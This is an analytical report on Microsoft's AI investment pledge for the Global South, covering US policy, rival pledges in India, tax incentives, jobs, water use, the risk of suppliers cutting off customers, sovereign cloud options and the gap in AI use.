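Smith doubts that private capital alone can compete with subsidised Chinese companies in Africa. He wants development banks and other public lenders to help pay for data centres and reduce the cost of electricity. heise online's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* reports that he doesn't want public money for American AI companies themselves. He also wants lighter regulation and more practical export controls.

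The distinction is less sharp than it sounds. If a development bank lends money for a data centre in Ethiopia, Microsoft could build it, supply it or rent space in it. Cheaper electricity would also lower Microsoft's costs. Such finance could still be worthwhile, because African hospitals and companies would benefit too.

In Kenya, for example, a development bank could have shared the purchase guarantee that Microsoft and G42 wanted from the government. It could also have insisted on a smaller first stage, or on opening the data center to other cloud companies.

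### How does this fit American policy?

Microsoft's plan fits the Trump administration's policy of exporting American AI, but it clashes with a threat Trump made in November 2026. In July 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, which the government can support with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy. The policy aims to get other countries to build on American rather than Chinese technology, which is close to what Smith recommends. He and Crampton don't mention the policy in their blog post, where praise for Washington might have seemed inconsistent with promises to respect other countries' sovereignty.

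On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them", according to Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026). Trump gave no rate or starting date and said he hadn't yet told his officials. Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026) linked the threat to $160 billion of data centre investment planned in India.

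Smith responded on CBS two days later. He was open to discussing whether companies should train the most advanced models in the United States, but said most data centres provide everyday cloud services and have to be near their customers. He compared a data centre with a power plant, saying "You can't support Helsinki from New Jersey", according to Prokerala's *Microsoft defends overseas data centres after Trump threatens penalties*.

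Smith was exaggerating, since a signal can travel from Helsinki to New Jersey and back in about 66 milliseconds. For most services, data laws and customers' wish for local control are better reasons to build abroad.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke on the same programme, hadn't discussed the details with Trump but thought the president wanted to prevent a major transfer of technology. Neither Bessent nor Smith named India as a target, and Smith announced no change to Microsoft's plans there. A tax that covered ordinary cloud services would raise the cost of nearly everything in the infrastructure part of Microsoft's plan.

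### What have rivals pledged?

Amazon and Google announced their largest pledges for India in the months before the summit, while Reliance and Adani announced theirs during it. OpenAI and Anthropic announced partnerships rather than investment totals.

| Company | Announced | Amount | Period | Country | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2026 | $50 billion | To the end of the decade | Global South | Data centres, software, training and other programmes |
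| Google | October 2025 | $15 billion | 2026 to 2030 | India | An AI hub in Visakhapatnam with data centres, power and cables |
| Amazon | December 2025 | $35 billion | To 2030 | India | All its businesses, including shopping and delivery |
| Reliance | February 2026 | 10 trillion rupees ($110 billion) | Seven years | India | Data centres, power and a network of smaller computing sites |
| Adani | February 2026 | $100 billion | To 2035 | India | Data centres that run on renewable energy |
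| OpenAI | February 2026 | No sum given | None given | India | 100 megawatts of capacity from the Tata group, with room to grow to 1,000 |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | No sum given | None given | India | An office in Bengaluru and a partnership with Infosys |

Spread evenly over the years they cover, the pledges come to about $16 billion a year for Reliance, $10 billion for Adani, $7 billion for Amazon and $3 billion for Google. Microsoft's $17.5 billion for India is about $4.4 billion a year, which makes it a large foreign investor there, though Amazon has pledged more. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and support for exporters, so its data centre spending may well be closer to Microsoft's.

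Microsoft's pledge is unusual in covering the whole Global South, but partly because Microsoft combined its spending into one total. Amazon has announced its plans country by country, with about $5 billion to $6 billion each for Malaysia, Thailand, Saudi Arabia and Mexico. Including its plans for India, the total is more than $55 billion, although some of the plans run well into the 2030s. Amazon could therefore have announced a Global South total as large as Microsoft's without planning any new data centres.

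#### Why the pledges don't add up

The five pledges for India, including Microsoft's $17.5 billion, total about $278 billion. India may receive less than that, because the companies are one another's partners and customers as well as rivals. Google is developing its hub with an Adani joint venture. If Adani pays for a building and Google rents it, both may include the cost in their pledges. Microsoft runs two data centres in India with Reliance's Jio, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Unveils Its Biggest India Data Center Hub Amid AI Boom* (2026).

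Outlook India's $160 billion figure seems to come from an older count. *India's 2047 Tax Holiday*, an article on the February budget, lists nearly $70 billion of data centre investment under way and another $90 billion announced. The budget came out more than two weeks before Reliance and Adani made their pledges.

Large totals are also easier to promise over long periods. Adani has until 2035 to meet its pledge, by which time today's chips will be obsolete and current executives may have left. Google's pledge is smaller, but it specifies a city, partners and an end date, so outsiders can check it more easily than Adani's or Microsoft's.

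### What does India offer foreign cloud companies?

India's main incentive is a tax holiday until 31 March 2047, which the government proposed in its budget on 1 February 2026. It covers foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services to customers in other countries. Foreign companies must sell to customers in India through an Indian reseller, and those sales remain taxable (KPMG, 2026).

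The tax holiday removes the risk that officials will treat servers in Hyderabad as a foreign company's business presence in India and tax part of what it earns from customers in, say, Singapore.

An Indian company that runs the data centre still pays tax. If it belongs to the same group as the foreign cloud company, it can use a "safe harbour", under which the tax authorities accept a profit of 15% on its costs without argument. A Microsoft subsidiary that spent $100 million a year running a data centre would report a profit of $15 million and pay just under $4 million at India's usual corporate rate of about 25%. If its foreign parent earned $80 million by selling the data centre's services in Singapore, India would not tax that income.

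At first the government had to approve each foreign company and data centre individually. An August 2026 bill proposed to end that requirement and made clear that leased data centres could qualify (Prokerala, *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem*, 2026). The bill had become law by 19 August (India Briefing, *India’s Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026 Explained*, 2026), presumably with these changes.

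Nasscom, India's technology industry association, had lobbied for simpler rules and opposed using the tax holiday to impose conditions on investment, capacity or where companies buy equipment. This approach gives companies certainty, but India gives up a chance to ask for something in return, such as cheap computing time for its universities.

States also compete for data centres. A minister in Karnataka said neighbouring Andhra Pradesh had offered Google incentives worth 220 billion rupees (about $2.5 billion, or a sixth of Google's pledge) for the Visakhapatnam hub.

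The tax holiday can't easily explain Microsoft's largest Indian pledge, because the company made it two months before the budget, and Google and Amazon also announced theirs earlier. The three companies may have expected a tax break, but demand in India was evidently attractive enough without a guarantee of one. The holiday is more likely to affect how much foreign business they run from India and whether they expand further.

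### Have investors forced Microsoft to cut back?

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 5.5% on 5 November alone. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and what they would earn from it.

Microsoft's cash flow in the quarter to September was well above expectations, while rising costs were pushing some rivals to raise more money from investors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026). A company that pays for data centres from its own profits can keep building when borrowing becomes expensive.

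Microsoft's capital expenditure that quarter was below its forecast of more than $50 billion, but supplier delays had also held up spending, so the shortfall isn't clear evidence that the company is cutting back. Neither Microsoft nor the rivals in the table seem to have withdrawn a Global South pledge because of the fall in shares.

Microsoft has dropped or delayed individual projects. In October 2026 it pulled out of a deal to rent computing capacity from Nscale at a planned data centre in Loughton, near London (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026). Grid officials did not expect to supply the site with electricity until the 2030s (Hindustan Times, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale data center deal in UK*, 2026). In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had paused part of a planned campus near Jakarta, along with projects in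 several rich countries. Microsoft still opened its Indonesian cloud region the following month.

These cases suggest that delays in getting electricity and changing forecasts of demand threaten a project more immediately than a bad month on the stock market. But in a long slump, Microsoft could quietly postpone sites with few certain customers. Cancelling the whole Global South programme would not satisfy investors who want large cuts, because it is too small a part of the company's spending.

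Sunil Bharti Mittal, the chairman of Bharti Enterprises, thinks a slowdown in the United States could help India attract more projects. He may be right if companies move spending to cheaper or faster-growing markets. If they spend less everywhere, India will lose too. Mittal has an interest in the outcome, because his telecom company Airtel is a partner in Google's Indian hub.

### Is the development language mainly marketing?

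Investment made for profit has helped poor countries before. Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, launched the mobile payment service M-Pesa in 2007. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2% of the total, out of poverty. The British government helped pay for the pilot with a grant of about £1 million. Investment in AI could have a similar effect, especially where small grants pay for language data that companies then use in services people want.

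Profit also gives Microsoft a reason to keep a data centre running after public attention fades. Smith and Crampton argue that it is hard to imagine meeting the Global South's needs for data centres, connectivity and electricity without foreign investment. That is reasonable, since no philanthropic foundation could spend $8 billion a year on data centres for long.

Critics of such programmes can also cite a precedent. In 2015 Facebook offered Indians free access to a small set of websites, including its own. Facebook described this as a way to connect the poor, but opponents saw it as a way to recruit users. India's telecom regulator banned the practice in February 2016 because network companies were charging different prices for different content.

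Parts of Microsoft's programme have a similar double purpose, although the company isn't restricting which websites people can visit. A teacher who learns to plan lessons with Copilot may go on using it, and a nonprofit that starts with donated cloud services may later pay for more. The announcement also gave previously announced investments a new, more generous-sounding name. Microsoft made the announcement at a summit whose host was setting tax and data rules that would affect the company's profits.

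Microsoft's talk of development is therefore partly marketing, though its reasons for building the data centres may not affect how useful they are to an Indian hospital. Its motives matter most where the need is great but customers are few, and none of its main data centre projects is in a low-income country. The language projects are the best evidence of a broader purpose, because Microsoft can't expect to earn much from speakers of Tjwao, but they receive a tiny part of the money.

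## What do host countries gain, and what do they risk?

Building a data centre takes more than a thousand people, but running one often takes only a few dozen. A host country's lasting gain therefore has to come mainly from how local companies and public services use the computing. The greatest risk is that a foreign government can make Microsoft cut off a customer. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended an Indian oil refiner's email and cloud services for several days because of European sanctions. Microsoft sells several products that reduce this risk, but none eliminates it.

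### How many jobs does a data centre create?

Microsoft (2025) expected three new data centres around Hyderabad to need about 22.4 million hours of construction work and to provide more than 5,490 jobs at the busiest point. Those hours equal about 9,300 years of full-time work, if a builder works 2,400 hours a year. Builders gain from this work, but the jobs end when construction is finished.

Data centres create far fewer permanent jobs than construction jobs. The best independent evidence comes from Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Auditors for the state legislature reported in 2024 that a typical data centre there employs about 50 people full-time, compared with up to 1,500 at the peak of construction. At that rate, the three data centres near Hyderabad would employ about 150. They may be larger and have more staff, but even several times that number would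 be small compared with the 22,000 people Microsoft already employs in India.

Local suppliers also get a limited share of the spending, because most of it goes on chips and other equipment that India has to import. Indian companies can supply much of the rest, such as concrete, cabling and generators, and later provide security and maintenance.

#### What do governments collect?

Land sales bring in little money. Microsoft paid 1.64 billion rupees for 41 acres at Shadnagar and 720 million rupees for 52 acres at Chandanvelly, both near Hyderabad, according to Land Conflict Watch's *Data centre and dispossession*. The two purchases total about $31 million, or 1.6% of the 150 billion rupees the company planned to invest in the area over 15 years.

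Corporate tax could be low too. Under India's "safe harbour", a company that runs a data centre for a foreign parent pays tax equal to just under 4% of its costs. On costs of $15 billion, the size of Google's pledge for Visakhapatnam, the tax would be about $560 million. By comparison, a Karnataka minister said Andhra Pradesh had offered roughly $2.5 billion in incentives.

This comparison is rough, since governments also collect sales taxes and import duties, sales to Indian customers are taxable, and the minister may have exaggerated a rival's offer. But a state could easily give away more than it gets back, because it provides the incentives while corporate tax goes to the central government, which shares only part of it with the states.

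#### What do economic studies find?

IDC's Microsoft-sponsored study of Saudi Arabia is far more positive. Besides the $44 billion in revenue, it forecasts about 100,000 jobs between 2027 and 2030, according to Middle East AI News. The newsletter credits all the jobs to the new data centres, but if the centres' share of the jobs matched their 13.4% share of the revenue, they would account for about 13,400.

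Revenue also overstates what a country gains. If a Saudi company buys $60 of computing from Microsoft and uses it to provide a $100 service, the two companies together record $160 in revenue for a service worth $100, and much of the $60 may leave the country. To isolate Microsoft's effect, IDC would also have to subtract the revenue that Saudi companies could earn by using Google's or Oracle's local cloud instead.

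Independent research on internet access is more encouraging. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied 12 African countries as undersea cables brought them faster internet. Employment rates rose 3% to 13%, depending on the data, partly because more firms opened and exported. A local data centre probably has a smaller effect, because companies with a good connection can already rent computing power abroad.

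AI could also eliminate jobs. *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) reviews research suggesting that poorer countries have more jobs that AI would replace rather than complement, and less money for retraining. However, AI may affect a larger share of all jobs in rich countries.

India has a lot at stake because its IT service companies employ more than five million people. Four of these companies, including Infosys and TCS, have signed up for more than 400,000 Copilot subscriptions, according to Microsoft (2026). The companies could use the time saved to win more work or to hire fewer graduates.

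### How much water and power do the sites need?

Water use depends heavily on the cooling system. Many data centres evaporate water to remove heat, but Microsoft's new Hyderabad region uses air-cooled chillers that need no water for cooling. The last column of the table uses 135 litres per person per day, India's planning standard for cities.

| Site | Water per day | Type of figure | Equivalent household use |
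|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Hyderabad | None for cooling | Design | – |
| Microsoft, Querétaro, Mexico | 110,000 litres | Average use, fiscal 2025 | 800 people |
| Two Adani sites for Google, Visakhapatnam | 500,000 litres | Expected need | 3,700 people |
| Google, Canelones, Uruguay | 7.6 million litres | First design, later dropped | 56,000 people |

The figure for Visakhapatnam comes from The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. The figure for Querétaro comes from an annual total of 40 million litres that Microsoft gave the BBC. Uruguay's environment ministry released its figure after a researcher took legal action. Google's plan there caused protests during a severe drought in 2023, and the company switched to air cooling.

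Down To Earth's *India's digital thirst* reviewed the sustainability reports of six large data centre operators in India and found that the operators disclosed little about how much water they used or where it came from.

Air-cooled chillers generally use more electricity than evaporative cooling, and power stations need water too. Coal plants produce about 70% of India's electricity and use roughly 3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre drew 100 megawatts from the grid around the clock, coal plants would use about 5 million litres a day to supply their share, ten times the expected need of the two Visakhapatnam sites. Air cooling can still be the right choice in a dry place, because the power stations' water may come from a region with plenty of it.

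Microsoft has signed agreements in India for more than 1,000 megawatts of new solar and wind power, and over 630 megawatts are running. Because the sun and wind are intermittent, 1,000 megawatts of capacity produces about 250 megawatts on average. Microsoft doesn't publish how much power its Indian data centres use, so it is unclear how much of their demand these projects cover.

Microsoft says it matches all its electricity use with renewable energy, but it counts yearly, worldwide totals, so a wind farm in Texas can offset coal power it uses at night in Hyderabad. It has also pledged that by 2030 it will be "carbon negative", removing more carbon than it emits, and "water positive", returning more water than it uses. These pledges are global too, so the water pledge doesn't protect any particular village's lake.

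#### Local disputes

In Mekaguda, a village near Hyderabad, residents accuse Microsoft of encroaching on Tungakunta Lake, dumping industrial waste in it and blocking tracks they need for farming and grazing. Microsoft bought about 22 acres there in March 2022. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft's Telangana data center allegedly illegally dumping waste in local lake* reported that 56 residents petitioned the state's High Court in July 2023. In May 2024, a judge refused to order Microsoft to stop the alleged activities while the case was pending, but did not decide who was right.

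The petition also names 35 other companies and public bodies, so it may be hard to establish who caused any pollution. Microsoft had said in its environmental assessment that there were many small seasonal lakes and ponds within 15 kilometres, but no significantly large bodies of water, according to Scroll.in. A seasonal lake can matter a great deal to a farmer whose cattle drink from it. Air-cooled chillers don't address these complaints, which are about land, waste and access.

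Activists in Visakhapatnam say that when the state approved sites for Google, officials rushed the environmental clearance and bypassed public consultation, although 90% of one site overlaps with a reserve forest. Human Rights Forum's *Rescind Environmental Clearance for Vizag Hyperscale Data Center at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova* criticises a June 2026 clearance for ignoring the site's importance for local water and wildlife. Activists and lawyers also want India to treat data centres as a separate category with their own environmental review, according to Mongabay India's *India bets on data centres even as water energy use concerns mount* (2026). Microsoft isn't part of these projects, but a new category would presumably cover its future sites.

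### How can a foreign supplier cut off a customer?

Microsoft manages its public cloud remotely and checks users' accounts when they sign in, so it can suspend a customer even if the customer's data are stored locally. Governments can force it to do so through sanctions or export controls, and it can also suspend customers under its own terms of service. In September 2025 it disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store Palestinians' phone calls. Campaigners had demanded that Microsoft act, but governments worry about its power to do so.

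#### The Nayara case

Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in western India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. It has about 8% of the country's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, and on 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on the refinery because of the war in Ukraine.

Microsoft then suspended Nayara's services. Staff lost access to Outlook email and Teams, and Nayara turned to the Indian provider Rediff for temporary communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. In The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it couldn't reach "its own data" despite fully paid licences.

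Nayara sued, and on 28 July the Delhi High Court issued a notice to Microsoft. By the next hearing, two days later, Microsoft had restored the services. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara withdrew its petition and the judge left it free to return to court if problems recurred. The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had the right to suspend the services.

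Neither India nor the United States had imposed these sanctions, so an American company was applying European rules to an Indian customer. Keeping the data in India would not have protected Nayara, because Microsoft controlled access to it. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. That complaint has some merit, since Microsoft restored the services while the sanctions were still in place. Microsoft said it was discussing the matter with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

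#### Why SAP took 14 months

Nayara had a much longer dispute with SAP, the German company whose software it used for accounting. SAP's Indian subsidiary stopped supporting the software in July 2025. Nayara told the Delhi High Court that it couldn't issue invoices or install the changes it needed for new tax rules. SAP's lawyer replied that its officials could be jailed in Germany if they restored the service, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*.

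It took the court until 21 September 2026 to order SAP India to resume support. It held that Indian law governed the contract and that the subsidiary could provide the service, according to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026). But SAP India had said it couldn't do this without its parent company. An Indian court can order an Indian subsidiary to act, but that may not help if only engineers in Germany can produce the updates.

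The Hindustan Times opinion article *Starlink and the digital sovereignty question* (2026) argues that dependence threatens sovereignty when an outsider can interrupt an essential service and India cannot restore it before serious harm follows. By that standard, Nayara's email was a smaller problem than its accounting software, because Nayara quickly found a temporary replacement for email.

#### Access to AI models

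The United States can also stop foreigners from using particular AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. Because the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, running the models in an Indian data centre would not have preserved access.

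The government lifted the order after about three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to address security risks and report malicious activity. It can reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which limited the harm, but a hospital that had built a service around Fable 5 would have had to change models without warning.

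#### Handing over data

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad, when an American court issues a valid warrant. A company can challenge the warrant, particularly if it conflicts with another country's law. But the act's special procedure for such challenges applies only to countries that have an agreement with the United States, and India has none.

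In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft France executive, whether he could guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. A warrant has to concern a specific investigation, so the law doesn't give American officials free access to everything on Azure. The risk is probably small for most businesses, but a foreign ministry or a defence company has more reason to worry.

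### What can Microsoft's sovereign products prevent?

Microsoft sells three kinds of protection. They differ mainly in how much of the system it continues to run.

| Option | Can prevent | Cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in the public cloud | Accidental storage abroad; Microsoft reading stored data, if the customer alone has the encryption keys | Suspension of the service |
| Private installation without a connection to Microsoft | Remote suspension; Microsoft handing over data, because it doesn't hold them | Loss of updates, support and new AI models |
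| Cloud run by a national partner | Direct control of daily operations by Microsoft staff | Loss of Microsoft's software and support |

The public cloud option has been available from Microsoft's Indian regions since December 2025. It includes ready-made settings that enforce rules such as where data may be stored, according to TelecomTalk. Customers can also encrypt data with their own keys, but most programs, including AI models, have to decrypt data before working on it, so the keys alone don't fully protect it. Microsoft still controls the accounts, so this option would not have kept Nayara online.

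A private installation gives much stronger protection. Azure Local runs on equipment the customer owns, and since February 2026 it has been able to run without connecting to Microsoft's cloud. Phillips (2026), in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, says email and document servers can run this way too, with support until at least 2035. Microsoft also lets "qualified customers" run large AI models on their own equipment.

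A disconnected system would probably keep working in a dispute like Nayara's, but the customer could still lose security fixes, as Nayara did with SAP. The customer would also need its own engineers and chips, which many ministries in poorer countries can't afford.

In a national partnership, a local company runs Microsoft's software for customers. Phillips gives the example of Proximus in Luxembourg. In India, Microsoft operates two data centres with Jio. A joint project protects customers only if the local company can keep it running without Microsoft. To judge that, a government would need to know who employs the engineers, who holds the encryption keys and whether the partner may keep using the software if Microsoft withdraws.

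Microsoft has promised Europe more protection against losing service than it has promised the Global South. In April 2025 Smith told European governments that Microsoft would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services there. He also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them in an emergency. Smith and Crampton promise the Global South "attractive choices" in their blog post, but don't extend either commitment to it. India or Kenya could ask for the same terms without losing anything.

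#### The Trusted Tech Alliance

On 13 February 2026, five days before the New Delhi announcement, Microsoft and 15 other companies launched the Trusted Tech Alliance at a security conference in Munich. They include Cassava Technologies from Africa and Reliance's Jio Platforms from India. Microsoft (2026) lists five principles:

- transparent corporate governance and ethical conduct;
- operational transparency, secure development and independent assessment;
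- robust oversight of security and supply chains;
- an open, cooperative, inclusive and resilient digital ecosystem;
- respect for the rule of law and data protection.

Independent assessment could help customers find out whether a product is secure. But the principles can't stop a government from ordering a cut-off, and "respect for the rule of law" doesn't settle which law to follow when two countries' laws conflict. When the alliance began, SAP, which is a member, was arguing in Delhi that European law prevented it from honouring an Indian contract.

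### Does such investment repeat colonial patterns?

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in 2020 that Western technology companies were carrying out an "algorithmic colonization" of Africa. In her view, imported AI is poorly suited to African problems, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. Ulises Mejias, a Mexican-born media scholar, and Nick Couldry compare companies' collection of personal data to the way colonial powers took land and resources.

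In India, Vivek Raghavan has warned of "technological colonisation", though he has an interest in the matter because Sarvam AI, the company he co-founded, sells Indian models. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) argues that the American order on Anthropic's models strengthened his case. Singh, a retired Indian general, draws the same lesson in *The Anthropic Suspension* (2026) and calls for heavy investment in domestic AI.

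The evidence of risk to host countries is strongest on profits and standards. Foreign investors expect to take profits home, and India has promised that until 2047 it will not tax what foreign cloud companies earn from customers abroad. The agreement that gave Microsoft's Emirati partner G42 access to American chips requires G42 to meet American security standards. By contrast, Indians write the questions and rate the answers for Samiksha, a language test for AI.

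The claim about data fits Microsoft's cloud less well than social media companies, which make money from users' data. Smith and Crampton promise that customers will keep control of their inventions and intellectual property. But Microsoft does collect usage data, including from Windows.

The comparison with colonial rule is weakest on consent, because independent governments can refuse. Kenya would not give Microsoft and G42 the purchase guarantee they wanted, and India banned Facebook's free internet service. But a small country that needs computing has less bargaining power than India, and villagers in Mekaguda may feel that nobody asked for their consent.

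#### How do Microsoft and host governments reply?

Crampton replies that sovereignty "doesn't mean doing it alone" (Euronews, *'AI sovereignty doesn't mean doing it alone,' says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief*, 2026). Microsoft presents sovereignty as giving priority to local languages, culture and values rather than building isolated national systems (Chang, *Microsoft promotes AI sovereignty through local data*, 2026). These are worthwhile aims, but they don't settle who controls the system, since the US government could still order the maker of a fluent Hindi model to switch it off.

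Microsoft acknowledges the political risk. At its "Sovereignty Summit" in Cape Town in June 2026, its head of government sales, Didier Ongena, said it was unsurprising that big powers were competing over such an important technology (Carew, 2026, *Rethinking digital sovereignty in the AI era*). The American order on Anthropic's models came eight days later.

India's government has welcomed the investment. After meeting Nadella in December 2025, Modi said he was happy that India would receive Microsoft's largest-ever investment in Asia. The labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, said that adding AI to the ministry's job platforms would bring India closer to providing social protection for a billion people, according to HCAMag's *Microsoft announces $17.5 billion investment in India*. The government also pays for domestic AI.

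### What alternatives are governments paying for?

*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) reports that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, thinks the order on Anthropic's models encouraged such efforts. He also argues that no country, not even the United States or China, can develop AI entirely alone.

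India's main programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. Private Indian companies supply more than 38,000 AI chips, and the government subsidises their use by start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Users pay about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, well below the $2.50 to $3 that the Indian government gives as the global rate, though not all the chips are top models.

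Microsoft's $17.5 billion pledge is 14 times the mission's budget, but a university gains more from cheap access to a few hundred chips than from a large commercial data centre it can't afford to use.

The mission also helps Indian companies train their own models. It gave Sarvam AI access to 4,096 H100 chips, and the company presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at the New Delhi summit. These models are probably well behind the best American ones, but a ministry can run them on its own computers. India still depends on American chips to train them, so Washington could restrict its access to the next generation of hardware.

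Indian business leaders disagree about whether India should build its own frontier AI models. Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, who chairs the Tata group's parent company, want the country to concentrate on applications instead, according to Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models*. Both men's companies earn money by installing other firms' technology, but their argument has merit because an Indian company can write an application that works with several models and switch if it loses access to one.

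Chile's national AI centre and partners across Latin America launched Latam-GPT in February 2026. They adapted Meta's open Llama model, which was cheaper than training one from scratch. Meta could stop releasing new versions, but it can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

The same approach could protect users of Microsoft's cloud. A hospital could buy its everyday computing from Azure while keeping a current copy of its records and a smaller open model on its own machines. The backup would be slower and less capable, and staff would have to practise switching to it, but it would cost far less than building a national substitute for Azure.

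## Would the programme narrow the gap in AI use?

The programme would probably narrow the gap only a little. On generous assumptions, Microsoft's targets for internet access and training would close about a seventh of it. A little over half of the gap comes from poorer access to electricity and the internet, but about four-fifths of the money in the last reported year went on data centres. There is no good evidence that a local data centre makes people more likely to use AI.

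### What holds AI use back?

According to Microsoft's figures for early 2026, 98.1% of people in the North and 88.9% in the South have electricity. The figures for internet use are 90.1% and 65.7%; for basic digital skills, 70.1% and 48.2%; and for AI use, 27.5% and 15.4%.

Dividing each figure by the one before it gives the share of people at one stage who reach the next. In the South, about 74% of people with electricity are online (65.7 ÷ 88.9), compared with 92% in the North, so the North's share is 1.24 times as high. The last column of the table shows what AI use in the South would be if the South matched the North only at the stage in that row.

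| Stage | North | South | North ÷ South | AI use in the South if it matched the North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 | 17.0% |
| Online, among those with electricity | 91.8% | 73.9% | 1.24 | 19.1% |
| Digital skills, among those online | 77.8% | 73.4% | 1.06 | 16.3% |
| Use AI, among those with skills | 39.2% | 32.0% | 1.23 | 18.9% |

Apart from rounding, the four ratios multiply to the North's overall lead:

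*1.10 × 1.24 × 1.06 × 1.23 ≈ 1.79*

Electricity and internet access together account for a factor of 1.37, and the other two stages for a factor of 1.30. If the South had the North's levels of electricity and internet access and nothing else changed, 21.1% of its working-age people would use AI, and the gap would shrink from 12.1 percentage points to 6.4.

Skills make the smallest difference, which weakens the case for a programme that puts so much emphasis on training. But a good course could also help with the last stage, which covers everything else that affects AI use, including price, language, the kind of work people do and whether they know what a chatbot is for.

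The calculation is rough. The electricity and internet figures cover the whole population, while the AI figure covers only people aged 15 to 64. The internet data are from 2024, and many poor countries don't report digital skills. The method also assumes that every AI user has digital skills, everyone with digital skills is online and everyone online has electricity. But some people without electricity at home charge a phone at a shop, and someone who would fail a test of digital skills can still talk to a chatbot.

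Any error in Microsoft's estimate of AI use directly affects the last ratio. If its treatment of phones exaggerates the gap, and AI use in the North is really 1.5 times that in the South rather than 1.79 times, the last ratio falls from 1.23 to 1.03. Electricity, internet access and skills would then explain nearly the whole gap.

### Would people use AI if they were online?

Misra and colleagues looked at the 15 countries with the lowest internet use among the 111 for which they had separate estimates. On average, 9% of working-age people in those 15 countries used AI, compared with 17% across all 111. They then divided AI use by the share of the population that was online, to estimate use among the "connected population". On that measure, use was higher in the 15 countries (23%) than in the other 96 (20%). The adjustment raised Zambia's figure from 12% to 34% and Pakistan's from 10% to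 33%.

They conclude that the main barrier in these countries is lack of access rather than lack of demand. Surveys also suggest that demand is strong. The *Next-Billion AI Index* (2026) cites a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which about 57% of respondents in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in high-income economies.

People who are already online in a poor country tend to be richer, better educated and more likely to live in a city than those who are not. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that new internet users may have weaker digital skills and take up AI more slowly. If 30% of a country's people are online and 30% of those use AI, then 9% of the population uses AI. If internet access rose to 90% and the newcomers used AI at the same rate as existing users, AI use would triple to 27%. If only 10% of the newcomers used AI, it would reach 15%.

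The connected-population figures are probably too high as well. They divide the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI by the share of all people, including small children, who use the internet. In a country where 30% of all people but 40% of working-age people are online, 9% AI use would be reported as 30% of the connected population, when the true figure was 22.5%. The error is larger in countries with many children, which are mostly poor. It may help explain why Zambia's internet users seem more likely to use AI than Germany's, whose figure is 28%.

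The comparison group also matters, because many of the other 96 countries are in the South. Microsoft's averages imply that about 25% of internet users in the North and 20% in the South used AI in the first half of 2025. The 15 countries were therefore slightly behind the North even on this favourable measure.

Access is still a large part of the problem, but it involves more than building masts. In sub-Saharan Africa, people who live within range of a mobile network but don't use it far outnumber those who live out of range. The non-users need an affordable phone and data, and a reason to buy them.

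### How much could Microsoft's targets achieve?

The gap in the second quarter of 2026 was 12.6 percentage points, or about 530 million of the South's roughly 4.2 billion people of working age. Microsoft's targets are much smaller.

| Target | Generous assumption | New AI users | Effect on AI use in the South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access for 250 million people | All go online, and a quarter of the 150 million of working age use AI | 38 million | 0.9 points |
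| AI training for 20 million people worldwide and 20 million in India | No overlap, all in the South, and none would have used AI otherwise | 40 million | 1.0 points |

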